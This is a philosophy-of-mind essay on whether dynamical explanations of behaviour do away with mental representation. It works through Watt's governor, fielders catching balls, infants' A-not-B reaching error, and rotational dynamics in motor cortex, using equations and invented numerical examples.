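A steam engine that drives machinery has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed, even though the steam pressure and the load keep changing. An engineer could build a device that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the steam valve. It would need an internal symbol for the speed, which it would pass from one step to the next. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder pointed out that James Watt's eighteenth-century governor keeps the speed steady without any of these steps, and proposed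 it as a better model of the mind than a computer.

In Watt's governor, the flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the engine's steam valve. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and the valve lets in less steam, which slows the engine. If it runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

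Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. Then the arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left-hand side is the acceleration of the arm angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The last is friction at the hinges, which grows with the speed of the arms and stops them from swinging for ever. Van Gelder only sketches a further equation, in which the change in engine speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

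When the engine runs steadily, the arms stop moving and the first two terms cancel, which gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning 45 times a minute holds them at about 28 degrees, and one turning 55 times a minute holds them at about 54 degrees. So at steady speeds fast enough to lift the arms, one could work out the speed from the angle. Van Gelder thinks it is a mistake to say that the angle represents the speed, though he admits that it is tempting.

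He argues in part that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representation, and that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not be enough for representation anyway. He also denies that the correlation holds while the speed is changing, because the same angle can then go with different speeds. Suppose the load drops and the spindle jumps from 45 to 55 turns a minute. At that moment the arms are still at 28 degrees, the angle for a steady 45. They begin to rise towards 54 degrees, the angle for a steady 55, but their rise closes the valve, so the engine slows before they get there.

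The engine speed and the arm angle affect each other at every moment. Van Gelder's main argument is that this relation is too complex to describe as one thing standing for another, and that describing it requires the mathematics of coupled change.

### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that the angle of the arms does stand in for the speed, and that this is why the governor works. He uses a definition from the computer scientist Allen Newell, on which X designates Y for some process if the process takes X as its input and its behaviour thereby depends on Y. Here the process is the opening and closing of the valve, which takes the arm angle as its input and thereby depends on the speed.

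Bechtel's argument does not depend on whether engineers use the word "representation". The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Someone trying to understand the governor would need to learn this first. As for the lag, many representations take time to catch up with what they represent and can be partly wrong until they do.

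Bechtel is right that mutual influence doesn't rule out representation. An altimeter connected to an autopilot still measures height, even though it affects the height it measures. The equation for the arms also weakens van Gelder's argument, because it describes how the arms will move given the engine speed. Treating the engine and the arms as two connected parts is as legitimate as treating them as one system.

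The claim about lag is less convincing. If the angle misrepresents the speed whenever it lags, the arms are in error nearly every time the governor is correcting anything. A clearer case of error would be arms rusted in place at 28 degrees while the engine raced. We can call this an error because Watt installed the arms to respond to speed. A similar claim about neurons would need a theory of biological function, as with the filter in the visual cortex.

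The philosopher Anthony Chemero has asked what the word "representation" adds to the equations, which already predict everything the governor does. Bechtel's best answer would be that calling the arms a representation explains why the governor has them. But we could also explain the arms by saying that the valve needed something that moved with the engine's speed, and Ramsey would call them a relay.

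*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor using active inference, a theory on which living things act to reduce the errors in their predictions. The equations can be written so that the governor appears to have a model of the steam engine and to correct its predictions about the engine. The paper concludes that the model exists only for an observer, and that a theory which fits almost any system in this way may not explain much about minds.

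Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagree because they have different conceptions of representation, and this seems correct. Bechtel's conception is close to the use reading, with the designer supplying the function, and the governor shows how little that reading requires. Rupert takes no stand on whether such devices represent anything, but the governor's arms would not meet Rupert's conditions for a mental representation, because nothing the governor does calls for a psychological explanation.

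Van Gelder's position was also milder than his example suggests. He and the linguist Robert Port allowed that a dynamical system can store knowledge, and that its states or the paths it follows can represent things. They denied only that the laws governing its changes have to be stated in terms of those representations.

### Running to catch a ball

The valve and the arms are always in contact, but a fielder has to reach the ball's landing point before the ball does. The obvious explanation is that the fielder's brain calculates that point from the ball's speed and direction, then directs the legs there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described an easier method.

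Suppose a batter hits a ball from ground level with horizontal speed v, and it lands T seconds later. If we ignore air resistance, then after t seconds it still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to cover, and its height is ½gt(T − t). Someone standing where it will land sees it at an angle of elevation α, whose tangent is the height divided by the distance:

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

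The factor (T − t) cancels, so the tangent grows at a constant rate, g/(2v), for the whole flight. It does not cancel for a fielder standing too close or too far back. The table shows tan α for a ball that travels horizontally at 20 metres a second and lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away, with g rounded to 10.

| Time since the hit | Standing at 70 m | Standing at 80 m | Standing at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
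| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For a fielder standing at 70 metres, the tangent grows faster and faster because the ball is going overhead. At 90 metres its growth slows because the ball will drop short. A fielder can therefore run backwards when the growth speeds up and forwards when it slows.

This works for a moving fielder too. If the fielder runs so that tan α = ct, for some constant c, the horizontal distance to the ball is always its height divided by ct. As the height falls to zero, so does the distance, and the fielder and the ball arrive together. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so it still holds when there is air resistance, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. The fielder never needs to know where the ball will land.

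Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested this in a 1996 study. They filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls that a bowling machine fired towards them from 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of tan α close to zero. They ran through the place where the ball came down, arriving at the same time as the ball. Fielders who knew the landing point in advance could have run straight there and waited.

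This evidence does not rule out prediction, because a fielder who predicts the landing point may also take a path that keeps the tangent growing steadily. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) distinguished the explanations by using virtual reality to change a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players' movements followed the changes as they would if players used Chapman's method. Their movements did not fit the idea that players predict the ball's course, or a rival strategy of keeping the ball moving along a straight line in the visual field.

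People who use this method don't seem to know that they do. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) found that many people could not recognise a description of how their angle of gaze had changed during a catch they had just made. Some confidently chose descriptions of gaze changes that would have made them miss. So a person's belief about how to catch doesn't control the running.

### Gibson, Chemero and Favela

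The psychologist James Gibson thought that much of perception works in a similar way. On the traditional view, the image on the retina is poor evidence about the world, and the brain has to add knowledge to it to infer what is there. Gibson's ecological approach, which he set out most fully in 1979, starts from the patterns in light as an animal moves around. In the animal's normal surroundings, some of these patterns occur only when a particular situation holds. One example is the steady growth of tan α, which goes with being on course for a catch. An animal that detects such a pattern doesn't need to infer the situation. Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances in this way. Affordances are the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings offer, such as a ball's being catchable.

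Chemero combined this approach with dynamical explanation in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). The light guides the fielder's running and the running changes the light, so Chemero would explain the catch with equations that cover both. In *The Ecological Brain* (2024), Favela argues that neuroscientists can use the mathematics of complex systems to study the changing activity of neural populations as part of the animal–environment system. Hipólito, in *Representation Crisis*, a commentary on Favela and Machery's survey, places the ecological approach in a wider family of theories whose proponents prefer dynamical mathematics to neural computation. Proponents can still accept that people have mental representations. Hipólito regards these as a skill that people acquire from their culture over a lifetime, and denies that neural processes alone could produce them.

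The fielder example supports a more limited conclusion than Chemero wants. Chapman's method removes the need to represent the ball's path or landing point, but the fielder's nervous system still has to respond to changes in how fast tan α grows, and those responses have to affect the legs. By Newell's definition, some neural state then stands in for the way the angle is changing. Ecological psychologists answer that the brain detects this information and does not have to represent it. If "detect" means only that neurons respond reliably and usefully, they are describing what Bechtel calls a low-level representation, and the two sides could agree on every fact about the fielder's neurons.

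Even the light can satisfy Newell's definition. The fielder's legs respond to the growth of tan α, and so depend on whether the fielder is on course to meet the ball. The pattern of light therefore stands in for that fact, even though it is outside the fielder's head. Few defenders of representation would welcome this result, which suggests that standing in for something is too common a relation to decide the dispute.

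Good planning and Chapman's method can also produce the same movements. Boris Belousov and colleagues (2016) calculated the best plans for a catcher whose observations are noisy. These plans looked like the simple strategies psychologists had proposed when the catcher had time to watch the ball throughout its flight, but relied on prediction when the flight was short compared with the catcher's reaction time. Running that fits Chapman's equation therefore doesn't show by itself that the brain contains no model of the ball, although the virtual reality experiment provides some independent evidence for that conclusion.

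Cricket also includes tasks that the method doesn't cover. A fast bowler's ball reaches the batter in well under a second. Michael Land and McLeod (2000) recorded batsmen's eye movements and found that they watched the ball leave the bowling machine, then moved their gaze ahead to where they expected it to bounce. The ball had not yet arrived there, so light from that spot could not have guided their gaze. They could have used light from the ball's early flight, but they had to use it to predict the bounce. Such prediction is much harder to describe as keeping a visible quantity steady.

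### Searching where the toy used to be

Light from the ball usually keeps guiding the fielder until the end of the action. Jean Piaget, the psychologist who founded much of the study of children's thinking, described an error that infants make when they can't see the object they are reaching for. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then, while the infant watches, the adult hides the toy at a nearby place B. After a short delay, infants of about eight to ten months often reach for A.

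Piaget explained this by what infants understand about objects. An adult thinks of a toy as something that exists in its own right and stays where someone put it. Piaget thought an infant at this age does not yet separate the toy from the action that made it appear. Reaching to A made the toy appear before, so the infant reaches there again.

In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith argued instead that the error arises from the way looking, remembering and reaching affect one another over a few seconds, and does not reveal what concept of an object the infant has. Psychologists had already found that small changes to the task could make the error appear or disappear, which is puzzling if the infant simply lacks a concept.

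Their model describes a field of activation over the possible directions of a reach. Let x be the direction and u(x, t) the activation for that direction at time t. A reach goes wherever the field has its peak. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, writes the general equation as follows:

τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′, t)) dx′

The constant τ sets how quickly activation changes. The term −u pulls activation back towards a negative resting level, h. S is the input to the field. In the infant's task, it combines the sight of the two hiding places, the extra attention drawn by hiding the toy, and a memory of previous reaches.

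The last term describes how different parts of the field affect each other. The function σ is close to zero when activation is low and close to one when it is high, so only strongly active parts have much effect. The function w determines what that effect is, and is positive for directions close together and negative for those further apart. Neighbouring directions therefore keep each other active while distant ones suppress each other, and the field tends to form a single peak.

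### What the equation predicts

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces the error. Suppose the resting level is −5, earlier reaches add 2 at A, and hiding the toy adds 6 at B. Consider first an infant whose field has no effective interaction, so that the last term is zero. At the end of the hiding, activation is −3 at A and 1 at B. If the infant can reach immediately, the reach goes to B. But once the toy is out of sight, activation at B falls:

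u(B) = −5 + 6e^(−t/τ)

Activation at A stays at −3, because the memory of earlier reaches changes only slowly. Activation at B falls to the same level when 6e^(−t/τ) = 2, at t = τ ln 3, or about 1.1τ. An infant who has to wait longer than that reaches for A.

Now suppose that in an older infant the interaction adds 8 wherever activation is above zero. Hiding the toy at B raises activation there above zero, and the interaction then raises it to 9. When the toy disappears, activation falls only to −5 + 8 = 3. This is still above zero, so the interaction continues, and the peak remains until something disturbs it. This infant reaches for B even after a long delay. In the model, older infants succeed because the field is better able to sustain itself.

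The effect of delay fits what Adele Diamond reported in 1985. She followed 25 infants and found that the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds at seven and a half months to more than ten seconds at twelve months.

The model also predicts that a more noticeable cue will remain effective after a longer delay. If hiding the toy adds 12 at B instead of 6, activation at B takes 1.8τ to fall to the level at A. Melissa Clearfield and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how noticeable the cue was and letting infants reach either immediately or after three seconds. Infants needed a more noticeable cue to avoid the error when they had to wait.

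Spencer and Schöner (2003), in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*, report that infants of eight to ten months are also less likely to reach for A if someone changes their posture just before hiding the toy at B. Smith and Thelen found the same when infants wore wrist weights for the reaches to A but not for the reach to B, or the reverse. According to the model, the infants remember a particular kind of reach, and this memory has less influence on a reach that feels different. If halving the memory input is enough to represent this in the example, activation at B again stays ahead for 1.8τ.

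These results are hard to explain on Piaget's account, because standing up shouldn't teach an infant that hidden toys continue to exist. Smith, Thelen and colleagues had also shown in 1999 that infants make the error when there is no hidden toy and the adult just waves the lid of one hiding place and puts it down. A mistaken idea about a hidden toy can't explain that error, but an account based on reaching can.

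Infants may still have expectations about hidden objects. Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman (1998) showed infants a toy being hidden at B and later found at A. The infants looked longer at this than at a toy found where it had been hidden, even after delays that lead infants to reach to the wrong place. They apparently kept some information about the toy that did not control their reaching. Thelen's group could add another field for looking, but then they would need to explain why information in one field is unavailable to the other, and the finding that posture affects reaching does not explain this.

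### Representation in all but name

The self-sustaining peak continues after its cause has gone, a feature that neither the governor nor the fielder's response to the ball requires. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that dynamical examples seemed to do without representations because the system was always responding to something present, and that planning or acting on something absent was more likely to need them. The infant's task is a modest example of acting on something absent, since the toy is only a few centimetres under a lid.

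Spencer and Schöner call peaks of this kind "representational states", though they acknowledge that the phrase may alarm dynamical theorists. They mean that a pattern of activity reflecting an event is presented to the nervous system again after the original input has ended. They prefer "representational state" to "representation" because they don't want readers to imagine a static object stored in the head, when the peak is part of the same continuous activity that produces the reach.

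The model has most of what the earlier cases required. The older infant's peak carries information about where the toy went, controls the reach because it carries that information, and persists in the toy's absence. The equation gives the field two stable states for the same input, and which state it is in depends on what the infant saw. The peak also recovers if the infant's arm is nudged or the lid wobbles slightly. An opponent could call the peak a causal mediator that lasts a few seconds, but it is more than a delayed effect of what the infant saw. Any explanation of the older infant's success has to mention something that preserves the difference between a toy at A and a toy at B.

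The best candidate for a representation in this model explains why older infants get the task right. Younger infants make the error because the equivalent activity fades. Thelen's group rejected Piaget's claim that infants acquire a concept of an object, but their model still includes a change that lets a child act on something out of sight.

It is less clear whether the peak represents the toy as being at B or specifies a reach towards B. The difference matters most when the infant reaches for A. If the peak at A means that the toy is there, it is false. If it is more like an instruction to reach for A, the infant carries it out correctly, and the only failure is that the toy isn't there. Philosophers call the first kind of content descriptive and the second directive.

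The effects of posture and wrist weights suggest that the memory is of a reach. So does an experiment by Gavin Bremner and Peter Bryant (1977), who moved infants to the other side of the table after they had found the toy at A. The infants tended to repeat the same movement, which now took their hand to the other hiding place. But Bremner found in 1978 that putting clearly different covers on the hiding places helped infants keep track of the place itself. The infant's activity doesn't seem to have a single fixed content, even in so simple a task.

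Millikan has a way to accept both kinds of content. She argues that simple signals often both describe a situation and direct a response, without separating the two. On her view, the peak at B could mean roughly "toy there, reach there". The younger infant's peak at A would then be wrong about the toy even though the hand went where the peak directed it. This gives the peak a standard of error, but that standard depends on what the peak is for, which isn't part of the field equation.

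### Whether dynamics replaces content

Some dynamical explanations leave no obvious place for content. Spencer and Schöner describe experiments in which adults moved their index fingers rhythmically. At a comfortable speed, they could move the fingers together or alternately. As they went faster, the alternating pattern became less steady, until they unintentionally switched to moving the fingers together.

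Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this in 1985 with an equation for the relative phase φ, which is 0 when the fingers move together and π when they alternate:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive. Suppose a small disturbance ε moves the fingers away from alternation, so that φ = π + ε. The equation then gives dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε. The disturbance dies out if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is smaller. If the ratio b/a falls as people speed up, alternation must eventually break down. Near φ = 0, the same calculation gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so moving together is always stable.

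This explanation includes no representations, and adding a representation of the fingers would not improve the prediction. The equation also doesn't identify which parts of the body or brain produce the pattern. Bechtel thinks some dynamical models explain behaviour this way, by showing that it follows from a general law. Other explanations in biology and psychology identify the parts of a mechanism and what they do. Bechtel regards the two kinds as compatible, since a law can describe a pattern that a mechanism produces.

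Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and so may have room for representations. The infant model fits this description better than the finger equation does, because it separates the effect of seeing the toy from that of remembering earlier reaches and specifies how each contributes to the movement. Experiments on infants' reaching test only the model's predictions about behaviour, so they do not establish whether the brain contains a corresponding field.

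Chemero could answer that the equation still does all the explaining, but the equation alone doesn't explain why an infant reaches for a toy. The same mathematics could describe patches of heat on a metal bar that warm their neighbours and cool more distant parts. To apply it to an infant, Thelen's group had to say that x is a direction in which the infant can reach and that one part of S comes from seeing a toy hidden there. Egan would count these links as facts about how the mechanism is connected to its surroundings, and add the content as a gloss. A realist would say that the links, together with what the peak is for, give the peak its content.

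The field equation is compatible with both views. It explains how a state can outlast its cause and remain ready to guide a movement, and a theory of content needs some mechanism for this. The equation does not determine whether the state at A misrepresents where the toy is, because the activation follows the equation whether the infant finds the toy or an empty hiding place.

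## Motor cortex: coding movement or generating it

The experiments on infants' reaching recorded only behaviour, but in monkeys researchers can record from the motor cortex, a strip of the brain that sends signals to the muscles through the spinal cord. At first they mostly looked for the feature of a movement that each cell signals, just as they had looked for the visual feature that each cell in the visual cortex signals. Others now regard the cells as parts of a system that produces movement, and think the cells need not signal anything about the movement.

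### Cells that vote for a direction

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner trained monkeys to hold down a central button and then push whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They recorded from 282 neurons in the part of the motor cortex that serves the arm. For 224 of them, the firing rate during the reach followed a simple rule:

rate = b + k cos θ

Each cell has a preferred direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the movement. The cell fires fastest, at b + k, when the monkey moves its arm in the preferred direction, and slowest, at b − k, when the arm moves the opposite way. In between, the rate changes so gradually that one cell's firing indicates the arm's direction only roughly.

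Georgopoulos's group combined the cells' activity to predict the movement precisely. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the difference between its firing rate and b. If the rate is below b, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is called the population vector.

Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, each with b = 20 spikes a second and k = 10. For a movement to the right, angled 30 degrees upwards, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. Subtracting the left cell's rate from the right cell's gives 17.3 to the right, and subtracting the down cell's rate from the up cell's gives 10 upwards. An arrow with those components points 30 degrees above the horizontal, the direction of the movement.

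With the real cells, the population vector pointed very close to the direction of the reach. In related experiments where monkeys had to wait before moving, the vector pointed in the direction of the coming movement during the wait. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, note that researchers have also applied the coding view in devices that convert neural activity into movements of a prosthetic limb.

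The population vector is a decoder, so its success doesn't show what the cells contribute to the movement. The cosine rule doesn't show this either, because a cell whose firing simply follows how fast one muscle shortens could also fit it. For small movements at a fixed speed, that rate is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the movement and the direction that shortens the muscle most, so the cell would appear to prefer a direction in space. Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi raised this possibility in 1988.

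### Fetz's doubt

One way to find out what a cell signals is to compare how well different features of a movement predict its firing. *Movement Parameters and Neural Activity in Motor Cortex and Area 5* (1994) reports such a comparison for 290 cells in the motor cortex and 207 in area 5, part of the parietal cortex. A statistical model predicted each cell's firing from the direction of the target and the position, velocity and acceleration of the hand, allowing for a delay of up to 200 milliseconds either way. The model accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in firing for a typical cell in the motor cortex.

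A good fit of this kind is hard to interpret because the variables depend on each other. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. A cell whose firing tracked only one of them would usually correlate with the others too, at some delay.

Experimenters can separate some of the variables by changing the task. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which monkeys made the same wrist movements with the hand in three postures, which changed the muscles they needed. About half the cells kept the same preferred direction. In other experiments, most cells' preferred directions changed when the monkey moved against a load or reached in a different part of space. Preferred directions can even change during a single reach.

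*Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (Fetz, 1994; first published 1992) argued that the evidence for coding was selective, because researchers tended to pick out cells with a recognisable relation to the task and ignore those with complicated relations or none. Fetz concentrated on cells with a demonstrable link to the motoneurons, the spinal neurons that make muscles contract. He identified these cells by averaging a muscle's electrical activity after each of a cell's spikes and looking for a brief, consistent effect. If the motor cortex codes force, these cells should show it clearly, but their firing was related in many different ways to the force their muscles produced.

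In *Saving the baby*, a reply to critics, Fetz acknowledged that some evidence favours coding. Certain cells follow steady force more closely than do the individual motor units that produce it. But he added that as researchers use more tasks to test what cells code, fewer cells keep a consistent correlation. He also pointed to simulated networks that produce movements. Some of their units behave in ways that make no sense individually, perhaps because their inappropriate contributions cancel out. Researchers can find out what a simulated unit does by tracing its connections, but when recording from an animal they have to guess.

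### Activity as movement through a space

The coding view treats a cell's firing at each moment as a function of features of the movement, such as the hand's velocity. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues instead proposed that the rate at which the whole population's activity changes is a function of its present activity, plus any input from outside.

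They describe the population with a state space. If you record from two neurons, you can plot one firing rate along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis, so the activity at each moment is a single point. As the rates change, the point traces a path. With a hundred neurons the space has a hundred axes, but the idea is the same. The simplest rule for how the point moves, leaving out input, is

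dx/dt = Mx

where x is the list of firing rates and M is a table of numbers. Each number gives the effect of the activity along one axis on the rate of change along another. The equation therefore assigns a direction and a speed to every point in the space. If the first axis pushes the second up as strongly as the second pushes the first down, the point goes round in a circle. A pendulum is similar. The bob swings back and forth, but a plot of its position against its velocity goes round and round.

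Churchland's group recorded from the motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex of four monkeys, which made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curving around barriers. The monkeys saw the target, then waited for a signal to move, which gave them time to prepare. For each data set, the group reduced the neural population's average activity to the six dimensions that captured the most variation, then looked for the plane in which that activity rotated most strongly.

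For the first 200 milliseconds after preparation gave way to movement, the state rotated in that plane. It rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches themselves went in opposite directions or curved in opposite ways. The plane captured 28 per cent of the variation in the data on average, and two or three such planes captured 50 to 70 per cent. The activity of simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration, did not rotate consistently, and neither did the activity of the monkeys' muscles.

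Although reaching is not rhythmic, Churchland and colleagues showed that adding one fast and one slow rotation reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity during reaches almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The rotations' starting points differed between reaches, but their speeds stayed the same.

### A reach from two numbers

A simpler invented example shows how such a system could appear to code movement. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activity of two groups of neurons, measured as changes from their resting rates, so that they can be negative. Suppose that

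dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

where ω sets the speed of rotation. If the state starts at (1, 0), then at time t it is (cos ωt, sin ωt).

The muscles respond to a fixed weighted sum of the two activities. For simplicity, let the weights be 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. One muscle pulls the hand to the right when the sum is positive, and the opposing muscle pulls it to the left when the sum is negative. If we ignore friction and choose suitable units, the hand's acceleration equals x₂. A hand that starts at rest then has the velocity (1 − cos ωt)/ω, which equals (1 − x₁)/ω.

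| Share of the cycle completed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, and acceleration of the hand | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Velocity of the hand, multiplied by ω | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the distance covered | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |

The hand speeds up, slows down and comes to rest further to the right. The equations for x₁ and x₂ contain no term for the hand, yet a physiologist who recorded this reach would find that x₂ matches the hand's acceleration perfectly and that x₁ has a correlation of −1 with its velocity. The physiologist would naturally report that the x₂ group codes acceleration and the x₁ group codes velocity. The x₁ group has no direct effect on the muscles, however, and contributes to the reach only by changing x₂.

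For a leftward reach, the state starts at (−1, 0) and rotates in the same direction as for a rightward reach. Before the movement, x₁ is higher for the rightward reach. Halfway through, it is higher for the leftward one, so its preferred direction has reversed. Churchland and colleagues note that real neurons often reverse in this way, and that a cell's preferences during preparation hardly predict its preferences during movement. If the physiologist combines data from the two reaches, the correlation between x₁ and velocity weakens from −1 to −0.58. Fetz reported that correlations also weakened when researchers tested cells in more tasks.

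The example shows that a correlation with velocity can be a side effect of how the system produces movement. It doesn't refute the coding view, since x₂ still matches acceleration in both reaches and also causes it. The two equations are also incomplete, because they leave out whatever holds the state still while the monkey waits and stops it after one cycle.

### Whether the rotations show how the cortex works

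In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argued that the rotations arise simply because neurons fire in a consistent sequence. They reanalysed recordings of 218 neurons from Churchland's study and ordered the neurons by when each fired most. The order was roughly the same for all 108 kinds of reach. They then simulated neurons unrelated to movement, each of which produced a single burst of random size one millisecond after the previous neuron. Churchland's method also produced rotations from these data, once the simulated bursts began earlier in some conditions than in others. The rotations disappeared when all the neurons fired together.

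The debate had begun before that. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, Jonathan Michaels's group found that the method could also produce rotations from neurons tuned to movement, and that the controls in the 2012 study could not tell the two cases apart. The group devised a stricter control, and a later, more elaborate one indicated that the structure in the recordings was more than a by-product of simpler features. Kuzmina and colleagues then analysed several data sets and concluded that rotations and waves of activity passing through a population are usually the same phenomenon.

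If that is right, pointing to a sequence doesn't explain the rotations away. In the invented example, x₁ peaks first and x₂ peaks a quarter of a cycle later, and this sequence moves the hand. The criticism does more to weaken the inference from a rotation to its cause. Suppose x₁ and x₂ had no effect on each other, and another part of the brain drove one with a cosine and the other with a sine. The recordings would be identical and M would fit them perfectly, but the numbers in M would not describe any influence within the motor cortex.

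Several findings support this worry. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes rotations in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, as monkeys corrected their posture after a device pushed the arm. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, the same study found rotations even in artificial networks without internal feedback connections. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports that rotations were weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects, which makes them less general than one might expect of a basic mechanism for movement.

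Churchland's group had pointed out that feedback from the arm can't explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotation, because the hand hasn't moved yet. This does not exclude input from elsewhere in the brain. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combined recorded firing rates with artificial connections. They concluded that input from outside the motor cortex, rather than activity generated within it, produced the changes of state during a reach.

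Other recent work suggests that rotations matter for behaviour, wherever they come from. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, identified a rotation in the brain activity of resting mice. When a cue arrived at a random time, the phase of the rotation predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. This result is a correlation, but an artefact of averaging over similar movements would not be expected to produce it. The dynamical view "now permeates systems neuroscience", according to the 2025 review *Embodied sensorimotor control*. The current dispute is over how far the motor cortex generates its own dynamics.

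### Circuits and spaces

Churchland and colleagues hoped that studying dynamics would help neuroscientists get past the argument about what single neurons in the motor cortex "code" or "represent". Whether it can do so depends on what kind of explanation a state space provides. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views of how the brain explains cognition. On the view they named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, particular neurons process signals and pass them to other neurons through particular connections, as in a reflex. On the view they named after the physicist John Hopfield, populations of neurons implement spaces, and cognition consists of movement within a space or transformations from one space to another. Which neurons are involved and how they connect is secondary on this view.

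Churchland's explanation of reaching is of the second kind, because any set of neurons that produced the same rotations would move the arm equally well. But Barack and Krakauer described their spaces as representational and did not intend them to replace representations. They defined cognition as computation over meaningful representations and argued that only the Hopfieldian view can explain it. For them, content belongs to the state of a population rather than to a single cell.

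However, plotting neural activity in a state space doesn't show that the activity represents anything. One can plot a pendulum's states in the same way, and nobody thinks that a pendulum represents its swing. So the mathematics alone doesn't settle whether states of the motor cortex are representations. That depends on what the states correspond to and how the rest of the system uses them.

Some researchers who adopt the dynamical view look for such correspondences. In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) found that each direction of reaching corresponded to a fixed path through state space, and the speed of the reach corresponded to how fast the state moved along that path. Churchland found instead that faster reaches had larger rotations at about the same speed. In both cases, features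 of the movement that were hard to find in single cells appear as features of a path. Likewise, in the invented example, the starting state determines whether the hand will go right or left, so a coding theorist could say that this state already represents the direction.

That would repeat the old inference from correlation to representation, applied to a larger vehicle. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei, 2025), a study of mice stepping over obstacles, offers a somewhat better case. The spinal cord produces the rhythm of walking, and the motor cortex has to adjust it at the right moment. Activity in the cortex reflected how close the obstacle was, even when the researchers removed either sight or bodily sensation. It also reflected which phase of the step the spinal cord had reached. Kirk and colleagues call these patterns representations, and their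 model combines them to produce a command at the right point in the step. The patterns therefore have a use in the model and concern things outside the cortex. But the mice may have relied on one sense when the other was missing, so the experiment doesn't show that the activity can stand in for an obstacle the mouse cannot detect at all.

### When a command is more than a trigger

A signal that an obstacle is near has descriptive content, whereas a command to step over it has directive content. Ward points out that philosophers have tested their accounts of representation almost entirely on descriptive cases, such as representations of edges, flies and places. Ramsey's challenge therefore needs a second version, which is to explain what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation of what to do.

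Ramsey worried that mere detectors would count as descriptive representations, and the corresponding worry about directive representations is that mere triggers would count. A motoneuron's firing makes a muscle contract, but Ward sees no reason to say that the firing represents the command "contract". Ward borrows another example from the philosopher Carolyn Price. The heart's beating distributes oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to distribute it.

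For Ward, directive content helps to explain how a system reliably achieves an outcome when the behaviour needed to achieve it varies. Suppose a state of the premotor cortex makes a monkey grasp an object. The same state leads to different movements of the arm and fingers depending on the object's shape and the hand's starting position. Saying that the state represents grasping explains what these movements have in common. But a motoneuron has only one way to make its muscle contract, so a causal explanation is enough. For the same reason, Ward denies that the arms of Watt's governor represent an instruction to the valve.

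On Ward's account, a directive state is therefore a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This requirement excludes the cerebellar activity that keeps you balanced while you throw a ball, because although you couldn't throw without it, it contributes to almost everything you do standing up. The state need not produce varied behaviour, as long as it could. If a monkey has always grasped in the same way but would use other fingers after an injury, the state behind its grasping still qualifies.

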